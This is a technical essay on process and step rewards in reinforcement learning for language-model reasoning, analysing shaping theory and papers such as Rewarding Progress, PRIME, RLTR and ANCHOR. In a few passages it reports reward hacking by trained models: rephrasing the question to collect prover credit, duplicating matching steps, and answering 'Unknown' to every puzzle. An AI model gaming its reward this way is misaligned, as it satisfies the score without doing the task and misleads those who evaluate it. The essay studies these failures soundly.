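The bakery problem shows how the rewards add up. The chances below are invented, on the assumption that the model is less practiced at counting in bags. A finished answer has a chance of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

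| Solution | Chance of success, from the question onward | Reward for each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48, then 18, then 3 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2, then 8, then 5, then 3 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 48, then 18, then 2 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, −0.9 | −0.4 |

Both correct solutions earn 0.6 in total, although they divide the problem differently and have different numbers of steps. Splitting a step into five smaller ones would not raise the total.

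### Why exact progress rewards change so little

Exact progress rewards are equal to the outcome reward plus potential-based shaping. Here the potential Φ of a partial solution is its chance of success, and a finished answer has potential zero, as the shaping theorem requires. Without a discount, the shaping bonus for a step is the potential after it minus the potential before it. For every step but the last, this is the change in the chance of success, which is the progress reward. On the last step, the bonus is −Φ, where Φ is the potential before that step, and the outcome reward R is 1 or 0. The total reward is R − Φ, which is again the progress reward.

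What this does to training depends on how the method assigns credit. Suppose first that one score covers the whole answer, as in ordinary GRPO. The bonuses telescope, and the score is

R − Φ(question)

Every answer to the same question loses the same amount, and GRPO cancels that loss when it subtracts the group's average score. If one answer in four is right and the question has potential 0.4, the scores are 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4. Their average is −0.15, so the right answer is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. Without the bonuses, the scores would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give the same differences. If all four answers are wrong, all four scores are −0.4 and the model learns nothing, just as it would without the bonuses.

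Other methods credit each step with its own reward and all later ones. A step taken from partial solution s then receives

R − Φ(s)

The model has already written s when it chooses a step, so the amount subtracted, Φ(s), is the same whichever step it chooses. A term like this is called a baseline, and subtracting it doesn't change the average update. The model's network gives each possible step an internal score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the model writes step A 75% of the time and step B 25% of the time, and Φ(s) is 0.4. Subtracting Φ(s) lowers A's score by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 each time A is sampled and raises it by 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 each time B is sampled. The average change to A's score is −0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves the general case using only the fact that the probabilities of the possible next steps add up to 1.

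The baseline does affect how noisy the updates are. If a solution is 90% likely to succeed, an accurate potential gives the next step a credit of 0.1 after a success and −0.9 after a failure, so the model makes small adjustments when the outcome is expected and large ones when it isn't. A potential of 10 would make every credit strongly negative. The average update would still be correct, but training would need far more samples to estimate it.

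Exact shaping therefore cannot by itself favor one decomposition here, unlike in the two-room example, where the learner relied on partial returns. It also cannot help a model that never succeeds, because the updates under the stepwise rule average to zero, even though individual updates may not be zero. A reward for partial success, such as the share of tests a program passes, can help such a model because it changes the objective.

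Details that seem minor can break the cancellation. The step-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's average step reward from every step before adding them up. The three bakery solutions earn 0.8 over ten steps, an average of 0.08. After the subtraction, the correct three-step solution totals 0.6 − 3 × 0.08 = 0.36, and the correct four-step one totals 0.28. The method favors solutions with fewer steps, although the original rewards did not. *TACO* (2026) uses a difference in potential to train models that call tools. It presents the shaping theorem as an argument for the form of its reward, not as a guarantee for the whole method, because GRPO normalizes the scores and the potential is only an estimate.

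### Crediting a step only with its own progress

The result changes if each step earns credit only for its own progress. Suppose a model starts the bakery problem by counting rolls half the time and bags the other half, and finishes correctly 50% of the time either way. A second model, used to estimate progress, succeeds 80% of the time after starting with rolls, 20% after starting with bags, and 50% when given only the question.

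| | Counting rolls | Counting bags |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of the opening step | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Later progress if the answer is right | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total if the answer is right | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two openings earn the same reward if each step gets credit for all later progress. But if each step gets credit only for its own progress, the opening that counts bags loses reward even when it leads to the right answer, because a later step gets the credit for the recovery. Training then moves the model towards the other model's preferred method. Step rewards can therefore favor one decomposition even when the grader makes no errors.

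The bias disappears if each estimate is the exact chance that the model being trained will reach the right answer. An opening then loses reward only if it leads to fewer right answers, and outcome rewards would discourage it just as much on average.

### Rewarding progress under another model

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use this departure from exact shaping on purpose. They call the model in training the base policy and the model that supplies the chances the prover. Each step receives

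(base policy's chance of success after the step) + α × (prover's progress on that step)

The first term is the usual credit for the outcome. The second covers only the step itself, so the prover's preferences don't cancel later.

Setlur and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the prover carefully. If the prover is the base policy, the average update is the same as with outcome rewards alone. If it is too weak, it fails after almost any step, so no step shows any progress. If it is too strong, it succeeds after almost any step, even one that merely restates the question, so steps again show little progress.

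One way to build a suitable prover is to give the base policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For a step that raises p from 0.05 to 0.2, the progress is:

| Attempts (K) | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
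| 32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

In experiments that used the rewards to guide a search, four attempts worked best. A prover of this type magnifies the differences between possible next steps but ranks them in the same order as the base policy, while a prover that is a different model can change the order. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one idealized update improves the base policy. The bound is higher when the prover distinguishes more sharply between the steps, and lower when its ratings conflict with the base policy's chances of success.

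In another experiment, a small network learned to write a hidden sequence of five symbols, with an outcome reward only if the whole sequence appeared. With progress rewards from a suitable prover, the network succeeded every time after 350 updates, while outcome rewards were ineffective. Provers outside a middle range of strength gave no benefit. Because the task has only one correct sequence, it shows how progress rewards speed up learning but not whether they suppress other correct answers.

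The main experiments trained Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models on mathematics problems. Progress rewards gave over 7% higher test accuracy than outcome rewards for both sizes, and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth as many training iterations. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models. Each policy soon became stronger than its prover but kept improving, so it was not simply copying a better model.

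The sixfold speedup doesn't include the compute needed to prepare the grader. For each base policy, the researchers collected more than 300,000 partial solutions and estimated each one's chance of success from about 20 completions, which required roughly 6 million completions in all. The comparison by Singh and colleagues showed that the compute used for such completions can outweigh the benefit of step rewards.

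The results are also good evidence that step rewards did not narrow the model on the problems tested. Progress rewards increased by more than 7% the share of problems the smaller model solved at least once, at every number of attempts up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained model did worse than the model before reinforcement learning. Combined with a search, the progress-trained model also solved problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to better exploration, since a useful step is rewarded even when the solution fails. But the results don't show whether the model used more varied methods, and the tests did not require a method different from those in training.

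### Is it harder to learn from outcomes alone?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcomes do not, in general, carry too little information to learn from efficiently, as the success of step rewards could suggest. They compare a fixed collection of attempts, each labeled only with its total reward, with one that also lists the reward for each step.

Their method looks for step rewards whose sum matches the total for each attempt as closely as possible. It then passes these inferred rewards to an algorithm designed for step rewards. With n attempts of H steps each, the error in the predicted value of a policy is at most of the order of

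H^1.5 × √(C × log(size of the set of candidate rewards) / n)

C measures how well the data cover that policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a state and how often that state and action appear together in the data. Algorithms that see the step rewards also need more data as C grows, so hiding those rewards multiplies the data needed by at most a polynomial in H, such as H³.

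This is surprising because many different sets of step rewards can have the same total. For example, an error of +1 on one step would cancel an error of −1 on another. Paths that meet in a shared state can expose such errors even without data on every complete path. If the rewards before that state were wrong by different amounts on different paths, the same continuation could not cancel all of the errors.

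For example, suppose an agent makes 30 two-way choices, and both options always lead to the same next room. In data from random choices, any given path appears about once in a billion attempts, but each option appears in half of them, so C is only 2. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound is then 30³ × 2 = 54,000 attempts instead of a billion. That is far fewer, but the polynomial factor of 30³ = 27,000 is not negligible in practice.

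The theorem assumes that one policy collected all the attempts independently, that the true step rewards are among the candidates, and that the data cover every state and action the new policy uses. If no attempt in the data counts in bags, C is infinite for a policy that does, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome. Human labels that mark a step as valid in a failed solution contain additional information, so the theorem doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that such labels produce better graders.

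Text also lacks the shared states that make the saving possible. Jia and colleagues note that when each action adds a token, the state contains everything written so far, so covering the states means covering whole solutions. The two kinds of feedback remain comparable in this setting, but both may require an impractical amount of data.

Their second main result is that a model that maximizes the sum of progress rewards also maximizes the original reward. The progress reward for an action is its advantage under some policy, which is the chance of success after the action minus the chance before it. The result holds for any policy, even a bad one, because the sum telescopes. The theorem covers the total over a whole attempt, so it doesn't cover the rule in *Rewarding Progress*, which credits a step only with its own advantage.

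Adding up the chances themselves can reward the wrong policy. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the policy that maximizes this sum falls short of the best possible result by at least a third of the maximum reward. If a strong prover has a 95% chance of success after each restatement of a question, a policy can earn 9.5 by restating the question ten times. In one of the Gemma experiments, policies rewarded with a strong prover's chances learned only to rephrase the question.

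Neither theorem concerns transfer. Both evaluate a policy on the task that supplied the data, with the same states and the same reward.

### Step scores from a grader that saw only outcomes

Progress rewards can also come from a grader that has never seen a step label. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model on whole solutions and defines its score for a solution as

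β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under a reference model)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. These terms serve as step scores. If a step is twice as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, its score is β × log 2, or about 0.69β. Training raises the total score for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones.

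Adding step labels to the training data did not further improve how well the graders selected solutions. Graders that selected well did not necessarily solve problems well, and only the worst grader improved at solving problems.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores in a method called PRIME. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and the grader trains on the results before scoring the steps. The grader can therefore be updated as the policy changes, without new step labels. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME then combines the later step scores with the outcome reward and compares each solution with the average of the others.

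PRIME's step scores also telescope, but they add up to the grader's score for the whole solution, which can differ between answers. If each step is credited with all later scores, the average update is therefore the same as if this learned score were added to the outcome reward. Apart from any effect of the normalization, dividing the score into steps changes only the noise in the updates. PRIME can still change which solutions the policy tends to produce, since the grader may score one correct solution above another.

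A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME improved by an average of 15.1% on a set of reasoning tests, compared with the same model before reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues report that it beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had the same starting point, on seven tests while using 10% as much training data. These comparisons don't isolate the contribution of the step scores, because the improvement includes whatever outcome rewards would have achieved alone, and the two finished models differ in nearly every part of their training. The tests covered mathematics and programming, the same subjects the model was trained on. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents and notes that PRIME works only when the outcome is simply right or wrong.

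### A bonus that remains at the end

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, state that their reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. They trained a grader to compare correct solutions by the quality of their reasoning, including whether they avoid unnecessary branches and repeated checks. With the weight used in the experiments, the reward is

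0 for a wrong answer, and 0.8 + 0.2q for a right one

where q is a quality score between 0 and 1.

The proof treats q as a potential that starts at zero for the bare question. The bonuses telescope, leaving the quality score of the finished answer. But that score depends on how the model wrote the answer, so it violates the condition on final potentials that Müller and Kudenko state explicitly in the work the proof cites.

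The proof fails for finished answers. It subtracts the potential from the value of every state, which would give a finished answer a value of minus its potential. But nothing follows a finished answer, so its value is zero, and the proof works there only if that potential is zero. The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be right, which a partial solution does not determine.

A small example confirms that the stated result is false. Suppose a model can write two correct solutions, with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.5. An outcome reward gives both solutions 1, so always writing either one is optimal. The new reward gives them 0.98 and 0.90, so always writing the first is the only optimal choice.

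Any correct answer earns at least 0.8 and any wrong answer earns 0, so a model that can always answer correctly cannot increase its reward by answering incorrectly. Real models are less reliable, and for them the quality bonus can reduce accuracy. For example, a style with a quality score of 0.9 that succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.882 on average, more than the 0.855 earned by a style with a quality score of 0.5 that succeeds 95% of the time.

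If the program subtracted the final potential, every answer's total bonus would be zero and GRPO would train on correctness alone. The grader therefore affects training only because the claimed invariance fails. In experiments with three models, the bonus raised average accuracy over outcome rewards by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points on science and general reasoning tests and by 2.0 to 3.8 points on mathematics tests. But rewarding a model for avoiding unnecessary branches could also discourage the exploration that an unfamiliar problem requires, which these accuracy figures do not measure.

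*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves a nonzero potential at the end of an episode to keep pushing the agent towards promising areas, even though this may change the best policy.

### Reasoning that another model can finish

In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) present reinforcement learning with transferable reward (RLTR), which rewards a model for partial reasoning that a different model can complete. "Transferable" refers to transfer between models, not between kinds of problem.

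The model in training writes a full solution. A program cuts the solution off at a random point, keeping between 30% and 90% of it, and a smaller model continues from there once. The model in training earns 1.0 if the smaller model reaches the right answer and 0.1 if its own full solution does, plus a reward for correct formatting.

On average, the main part of this reward is the smaller model's chance of success when it continues from the cut. Subtracting its chance of success when given only the question would turn this into a progress reward. GRPO's group average would cancel that subtraction, because the subtracted value is the same for every response to the question. RLTR can therefore be seen as rewarding progress up to a random point, without the later correction that exact shaping would make.

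The reward therefore depends on how the smaller model tends to solve problems. A correct solution that counts in bags earns only 0.1, excluding the formatting reward, if the smaller model cannot continue it. A solution with a mistake in its last line earns 1.0 if the smaller model finishes the earlier part correctly. The reward can therefore rank a wrong solution above a correct but unusual one, which can also happen when solutions are matched against a reference.

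In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 MATH problems and used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to finish the solutions. The table gives average accuracy for a single answer.

| Test | Before training | Outcome reward | RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
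| AMC 2023 | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 32.4% | 33.0% | 34.8% |

RLTR did better on all five, including the science questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. The gain on the science questions was small, at 1.8 points. The extra model added about 7% to the computation for each update, but RLTR reached 76.8% on MATH-500 with about two-thirds of the computation that outcome training used to reach 76.2%.

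RLTR also avoided a loss of range. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 95.2% of MATH-500 at least once, the outcome-trained model 92.2% and the RLTR model 95.0%. The results for majority votes among 64 answers were better as well, at 84.2% compared with 82.2% for outcome rewards. (The paper's abstract gives a gain of 3.6 points for 64 answers, but its detailed results show that gain for 16.)

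The benefits depended on the models. When a Llama model finished the solutions instead of a Qwen model of the same size, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 74.0%, below the result for outcome rewards. This drop suggests that some of what the trained Qwen model learned was to write solutions that a model from its own family could finish. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a smaller Llama model finishing its solutions, RLTR scored lower than outcome rewards on single answers (45.0% compared with 50.0%) but higher on majority votes among 64 answers (63.4% compared with 59.8%). None of the tests required methods beyond those needed for the training problems, so they don't show whether a preference for reasoning that a smaller model can follow would help or hurt on problems that require new methods.

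## Rewarding agreement with a reference solution

A program that generates practice problems can also generate a correct solution to each one. It can then compare a model's steps with that solution exactly, which avoids the mistakes a learned grader would make. Two experiments that used this method are the most direct tests of whether step rewards help on problems unlike those in training. Both found a benefit from checking the steps, but both also counted an answer as correct only if its steps matched the reference, which makes the benefit hard to interpret.

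### Longer chains of arithmetic

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) builds word problems from dependency graphs. Each node is a quantity, such as the number of elephants in a zoo, and arrows show which other quantities it depends on. The paper measures a problem's length by its number of arithmetic operations. A program can turn the same graph into a story about animals, schools or film festivals.

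The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They then applied GRPO to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve in 128 attempts. The final tests included problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the models almost never solved before reinforcement learning.

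To check the process, a parser reads the model's solution and rebuilds its graph. A quantity in the reference counts as correct if the solution includes it, calculates it from the same other quantities and gets the same value. The process score P is the share of reference quantities that are correct. If A is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two rewards are

mixed reward = αA + (1 − α)P

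strict reward = A if P = 1, and 0 otherwise

Adding the process check raised pass@1 on the longest problems by 4 to 5 percentage points over the outcome reward alone. Among the mixed rewards, α = 0.2 best balanced correct answers with consistent reasoning. The strict reward also improved results substantially.

The strict reward is even sparser than the outcome reward, because a solution must include every reference step as well as reach the right answer. Its advantage must therefore come from checking the process rather than from dense feedback.

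This process score also does not reward the padding that learned graders often encouraged. P is a share of the reference's quantities, so a model cannot raise it by splitting a step into smaller ones or adding easy steps.

The experiment tests transfer to greater depth. A problem with 18 operations needs a longer chain of steps than one with 12, but the steps are of the same kinds, so the reference's way of dividing the training problems also suits the test problems. The models also started out having seen only one style of solution, in which each line defines a quantity and calculates it from earlier ones, so a process reward had few alternative decompositions to suppress.

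Zhang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning extended a model's skills to an unfamiliar story setting if simple problems from that setting had made up at least 1% of the model's original training data. They did not compare the different rewards in those experiments.

### Following objects and finding missing events

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with a wider range of tasks. Its stories describe people giving, selling, lending, breaking and repairing objects, mixed with facts about family relationships. Deductive questions ask, for example, who has the red ball after all the events. Abductive questions ask for an event or starting fact omitted from the story. Inductive questions ask for a family-relationship rule that fits some examples, and analogy questions apply the relationship between two people to a new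 person.

Stories vary in depth (the number of events that affect the object in question) and in complexity, which depends on how much else happens. Ten levels of depth and six of complexity give 60 combinations. A model with 107 million parameters first learned from the eight easiest combinations. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning 15 times from the same starting model, each time with 220,000 tasks from a different selection of combinations.

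Their reward gives credit for the steps only when the final answer is right. Here P is 1 if the whole trace matches the reference and 0 otherwise:

reward = 0.8P + 0.2A if A = 1, and 0 if A = 0

The bakery problem shows how the rewards differ. The solution that counts in bags doesn't contain the reference's 48 or 18, and it calculates the final 3 from different quantities, so none of its steps match the reference's.

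| Solution | Outcome reward | Mixed reward, α = 0.2 | Strict reward | Steps count only if the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48, then 18, then 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, then 8, then 5, then 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 48, then 18, then 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed reward ranks the wrong answer above the unusual correct one. The reward in the last column prevents that, but it can still change which policy is best. A reference method that works a quarter of the time earns 0.25 on average, more than the 0.2 earned by an unusual method that always works.

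Zhu and colleagues varied the weight on the process from 0 to 1 for two of their selections. At a weight of 0, which rewards only the outcome, the model's single-attempt score on abductive questions fell below the starting model's in both cases. A weight of 0.2 was enough to reverse the drop. Scores on deductive questions were highest at 0.8. A weight of 1 gives the strict reward described above.

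These results appear to favor process checking even more than the arithmetic experiment does, because the outcome reward seems to have made one skill worse. But each setting had only one training run, and Zhu and colleagues warn against reading much into gaps of a few points.

### A skill that did not extend beyond its training region

Abductive reasoning transferred poorly even with the process reward. For the other three kinds of reasoning, gains on combinations of depth and complexity outside the training selection were about 50–70% as large as those inside it. Zhu and colleagues also compared the share of abductive questions solved within 128 attempts before and after training, using only combinations outside each selection. The trained model did worse than the starting model in six of the ten selections they tested and clearly better in none.

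| Training selection | Change on abductive questions outside it |
|---|---|
| Depth 1–4, complexity 1–2 | −0.7 points |
| Depth 1–4, complexity 3–4 | −1.2 points |
| Depth 1–4, complexity 5–6 | −4.8 points |
| Depth 5–7, complexity 1–2 | −3.3 points |
| Depth 8–10, complexity 1–2 | −4.8 points |
| Everything except depth 1–4 at complexity 1–2 | −17.9 points |

The largest loss, unlike the others, seems to show that the model forgot an old skill while learning to handle harder stories. This loss came from the selection that left out only the easiest stories, which the model had already practiced before reinforcement learning.

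Zhu and colleagues suggest that abductive questions are hard because the model has to reason backward through several events, and language models often struggle to reverse what they have learned. Larger models did better on both abductive and deductive questions but still scored lower on abductive ones. Between 51 million and 1.02 billion parameters, single-attempt scores rose from 20.7% to 33.5% on abductive questions and from 46.6% to 65.5% on deductive ones.

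The evidence doesn't justify blaming the process reward for the poor transfer. The same reward, in the same training runs, produced skills that did transfer on the other kinds of question. The comparison also lacks a model trained on outcomes alone. The sweep of process weights includes such models, but it has only one overall figure for each kind of reasoning, which doesn't separate familiar from unfamiliar combinations.

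The analogy questions show a different kind of narrowing. The starting model solved about 10% of them on the first attempt and 65% within 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, most models solved about 85% on the first attempt and hardly any more with further attempts, probably because they kept giving the same answers. One exception, a model trained only on deep and complex stories, solved about 55% on the first attempt and 85% within 128. The choice of training problems can therefore affect how varied a model's answers remain, even when the reward is the same.

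### When the test repeats the reward

The main objection to both studies concerns how they measure success. Zhang and colleagues count a solution as correct only if it contains every reference step and ends in the right answer. Zhu and colleagues apply a similar rule and, for deductive questions, also reject extra steps. The process rewards train models to meet this standard. In the arithmetic experiment, the strict reward gives a solution 1 exactly when the test would count it as correct.

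A model can therefore score higher without solving more problems. Suppose two models each get half the final answers right. If 80% of one model's right answers follow the reference and 90% of the other's do, their scores are 40% and 45%. That gap is as large as the gain from process checking in the arithmetic experiment.

The objection matters because some problems have more than one sensible solution. In one of the school problems, a city has 22 schools. Sixteen are medical schools and the rest are high schools and elementary schools, with two more elementary schools than high schools. The reference solution calls the number of high schools x, defines the number of elementary schools as x + 2 and uses the total to solve for x. One can also subtract 16 from 22 to get 6, take away the extra 2 and halve the remaining 4. This gives the correct answer of 2 high schools, but it would fail the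 test because it never calculates the number of elementary schools.

The abductive references are more restrictive. They start with the last event and work backward, listing who owns the object and whether it is intact before and after each event. In one story, a woman breaks a chess piece that she owns, and in the next event its new owner repairs it. Someone reading forward could notice the change of owner and correctly infer that an exchange is missing, but their trace would not match the reference.

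This could explain why the outcome reward appeared to damage abductive reasoning. That reward does nothing to keep a model working backward. If training made forward solutions more common, the score would fall even if the model found more of the missing events. The model may also have become worse at finding them. To tell these explanations apart, we would need the share of correct final answers. Neither study reports pass@k scores based on final answers, so we don't know whether process checking would keep its advantage under that metric.

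Scores for larger models suggest that the test partly measures whether a model follows the expected form. Zhu and colleagues gave existing models three worked examples before each question. GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% on deductive questions and 26.5% on abductive ones. Across all questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 24.7%, while the smaller Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 42.7%. The smaller model probably scored higher because it copied the examples more closely, not because it reasons much better.

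Checking the steps is still worthwhile. A model could guess the answer to the school problem because it is a small whole number, and outcome rewards can reinforce miracle steps. A score based only on final answers could therefore overrate the outcome-trained model. Zhang and colleagues also report that process-trained models make fewer structural errors in their solutions, which matters to anyone who has to read those solutions.

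Two figures would have largely resolved the question: the share of answers that were right, and the share of those right answers that had faulty steps. Uesato and colleagues reported both for human-graded solutions. The second figure should come from a checker that accepts any valid derivation, so that unusual but valid solutions aren't counted as faulty.

### The grade-school comparison

Palandye and colleagues did not test transfer. They describe their GSM8K results as final-answer accuracy, so their comparison should avoid this objection. Their model scored about ten points higher when rewarded only for matching steps than when rewarded only for right answers, and most mixed rewards gave results in between.

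| Weight on matching steps | Weight on the answer | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

A small amount of step reward gave a worse result than no step reward. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, but variation between training runs could also explain it.

A more serious problem is that the top figure, 63.73%, is not a possible score. The model answers each of the 1,319 test questions once, so 840 right answers would give an accuracy of 63.68%, and 841 would give 63.76%. The figure for the outcome reward does correspond exactly to 709 right answers.

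The top figure may be a misprint, or it may measure something other than accuracy. Palandye and colleagues took their accuracy figures from the mean reward that the training program recorded on the test set. If the program scored each model with the reward that model was trained on, then 63.73% is the average share of matching steps, not the share of right answers. This is consistent with a sample of 45 test questions, on which the same model's share of matching steps was 64%. The ten-point advantage is therefore less certain.

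The paper's abstract also conflicts with its table of trace measurements, which is based on the 45-question sample. The abstract reports that rewarding steps produced more valid steps and solutions closer in length to the reference, but the table shows the opposite.

| Training | Trace validity | Difference in length from the reference | Share of steps that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 3.00 steps | 0.79 |
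| Steps only | 0.22 | 6.49 steps | 0.64 |
| Answers only | 0.40 | 3.64 steps | 0.77 |
| 0.9 steps, 0.1 answers | 0.60 | 3.49 steps | 0.84 |

The model rewarded only for steps had the least valid traces, the longest solutions and the lowest share of matching steps, even though its reward measured that share. With so few questions, some of these differences may be noise.

The way the reward counts steps may explain the long solutions. The reward divides the number of matching steps by the number of steps the model wrote, whereas Zhang and colleagues divide by the number in the reference. Suppose a solution has two matching steps and one wrong one. If the program counts repeats, repeating a matching step raises the share of matching steps from 2/3 to 3/4. A length penalty applies only to solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference, so a fourth step would not trigger it.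 Palandye and colleagues observed models duplicating steps.

### Practicing an expert's next step

Final answers on separate tests provide better evidence in Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, each divided into numbered steps. The model sees the question and the expert's steps up to some point. It reasons privately, then writes the next step. The reward depends on how similar that step is to the expert's:

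similarity = 2M / T

T is the combined length of the two steps, and M is the length of the passages that match. A reply in the wrong format gets −1. Neither the private reasoning nor the final answer affects the reward.

This kind of similarity is only loosely related to correctness. If the expert writes "4×12=48" and the comparison runs character by character, the equivalent "12×4=48" shares "12" and "=48" with it and scores 2 × 5/14 ≈ 0.71. The incorrect "4×12=46" matches six of the seven characters and scores 2 × 6/14 ≈ 0.86.

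The training also gives the model little practice in deciding how to break a problem into steps, because after the first step it always continues from the expert's work. Deng and colleagues found that performance improved when they told the model the title of the expert's next step, such as "Coprime pairs". The title reveals the subgoal, so the model only has to fill in the details.

The model trained with this method did somewhat better than an outcome-trained one on four mathematics tests, where no expert steps were available. This suggests that rewarding one decomposition does not prevent transfer, since if it did, this method should be especially harmful. The table gives averages over 32 attempts for the first three tests and the result of a single attempt for Minerva.

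| Training | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 34.9% |
| Outcome reward | 52.0% | 11.1% | 7.4% | 33.8% |
| Outcome reward, starting from partial expert solutions | 52.5% | 10.0% | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| Similarity to expert steps | 51.5% | 13.2% | 7.1% | 36.4% |
| Similarity, then outcome reward | 52.1% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 36.4% |

Similarity training helped on AIME24 and Minerva and made almost no difference on the other two tests. Adding outcome training afterwards gave the best overall result, which suggests that the model could still learn from answers after practicing the expert's steps.

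Deng and colleagues report averages of 27.6% for similarity training and 24.5% for training with the outcome reward. These averages also include single-attempt scores on the three contests. The listed scores for similarity training average 26.9%, so either the reported average or one of the scores must be wrong. If 26.9% is correct, similarity training scored only slightly higher than outcome-reward training that starts from partial expert solutions, which averaged 26.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practicing on partly solved problems, with or without step scores.

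Rewarding the whole solution's similarity to the reference gave an average of 25.9%, so grading one step at a time seems to have helped a little. The method also discards questions on which all of the model's attempts earn nearly the same reward. Without this filter, the average was 24.7%, about the same as before training. The outcome-trained model had a similar filter, so the comparison between the two rewards is fair in this respect.

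Directly imitating the same expert was much worse. The model averaged 24.6% before training, 16.6% after training to reproduce the expert's full reasoning, and 16.3% after training on the shorter written solutions. Similarity rewards may have done less damage because they don't constrain the model's private reasoning and they compare several steps the model wrote itself.

Deng and colleagues also applied the method to software repair, using 5,000 records of successful work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When told which files to edit, the trained model fixed 14.8% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 5.8% for its starting model and 8.4% for an earlier model trained by imitation. When the models had to find the files themselves, the figures were 8.6%, 3.2% and 4.2%. The study did not include a model trained on outcome rewards, so it is unclear whether step rewards helped more than outcome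 rewards would have.

These tests are evidence that a model trained with similarity rewards can still solve new problems. They don't show how well it performs when the expert's usual method fails, because the researchers didn't choose the questions to test that. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the training method depends on expert solutions that divide cleanly into steps, and that it may work less well for tasks without that structure.

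### Adding the reference to the sampled answers

A reference solution can also help training without serving as a standard for each step. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles about restaurant prices. Each sentence relates the prices of two dishes, and the model has to follow a chain of 5 to 14 such relations to find one price. Half of the puzzles are missing a necessary relation, so the right answer is "Unknown".

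With ordinary GRPO, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to all of these puzzles, so they scored 100% on the unanswerable ones, 0% on the others and 50% overall. Once a model does this, every advantage is zero, so it can't learn to answer differently.

The proposed method, ANCHOR, puts the reference solution into each group as if the model had written it. If the model's own five answers are wrong and score 0 while the reference scores 1, the reference has an advantage of about 2.2 and each wrong answer about −0.4, so training raises the probability of the reference. Liu and colleagues prove that including the reference gives the GRPO update an extra term similar to the one in ordinary imitation training.

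| Model | Imitation | GRPO | ANCHOR | GRPO on easier puzzles first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 17.8% | 50.0% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 66.5% | 50.0% | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 53.7% | 50.0% | 65.7% | 94.1% |

Unlike step matching, ANCHOR gives a correct solution the same outcome reward whether or not it uses the reference's method. The reference is included in the group, so it gains probability, but so does a correct solution by another method. Suppose the model attempts the bakery problem five times and is right only once, by counting in bags. With the reference added, two of the six answers score 1, and both have the same positive advantage. The bag solution therefore gains probability, whereas the strict reward would give it nothing.

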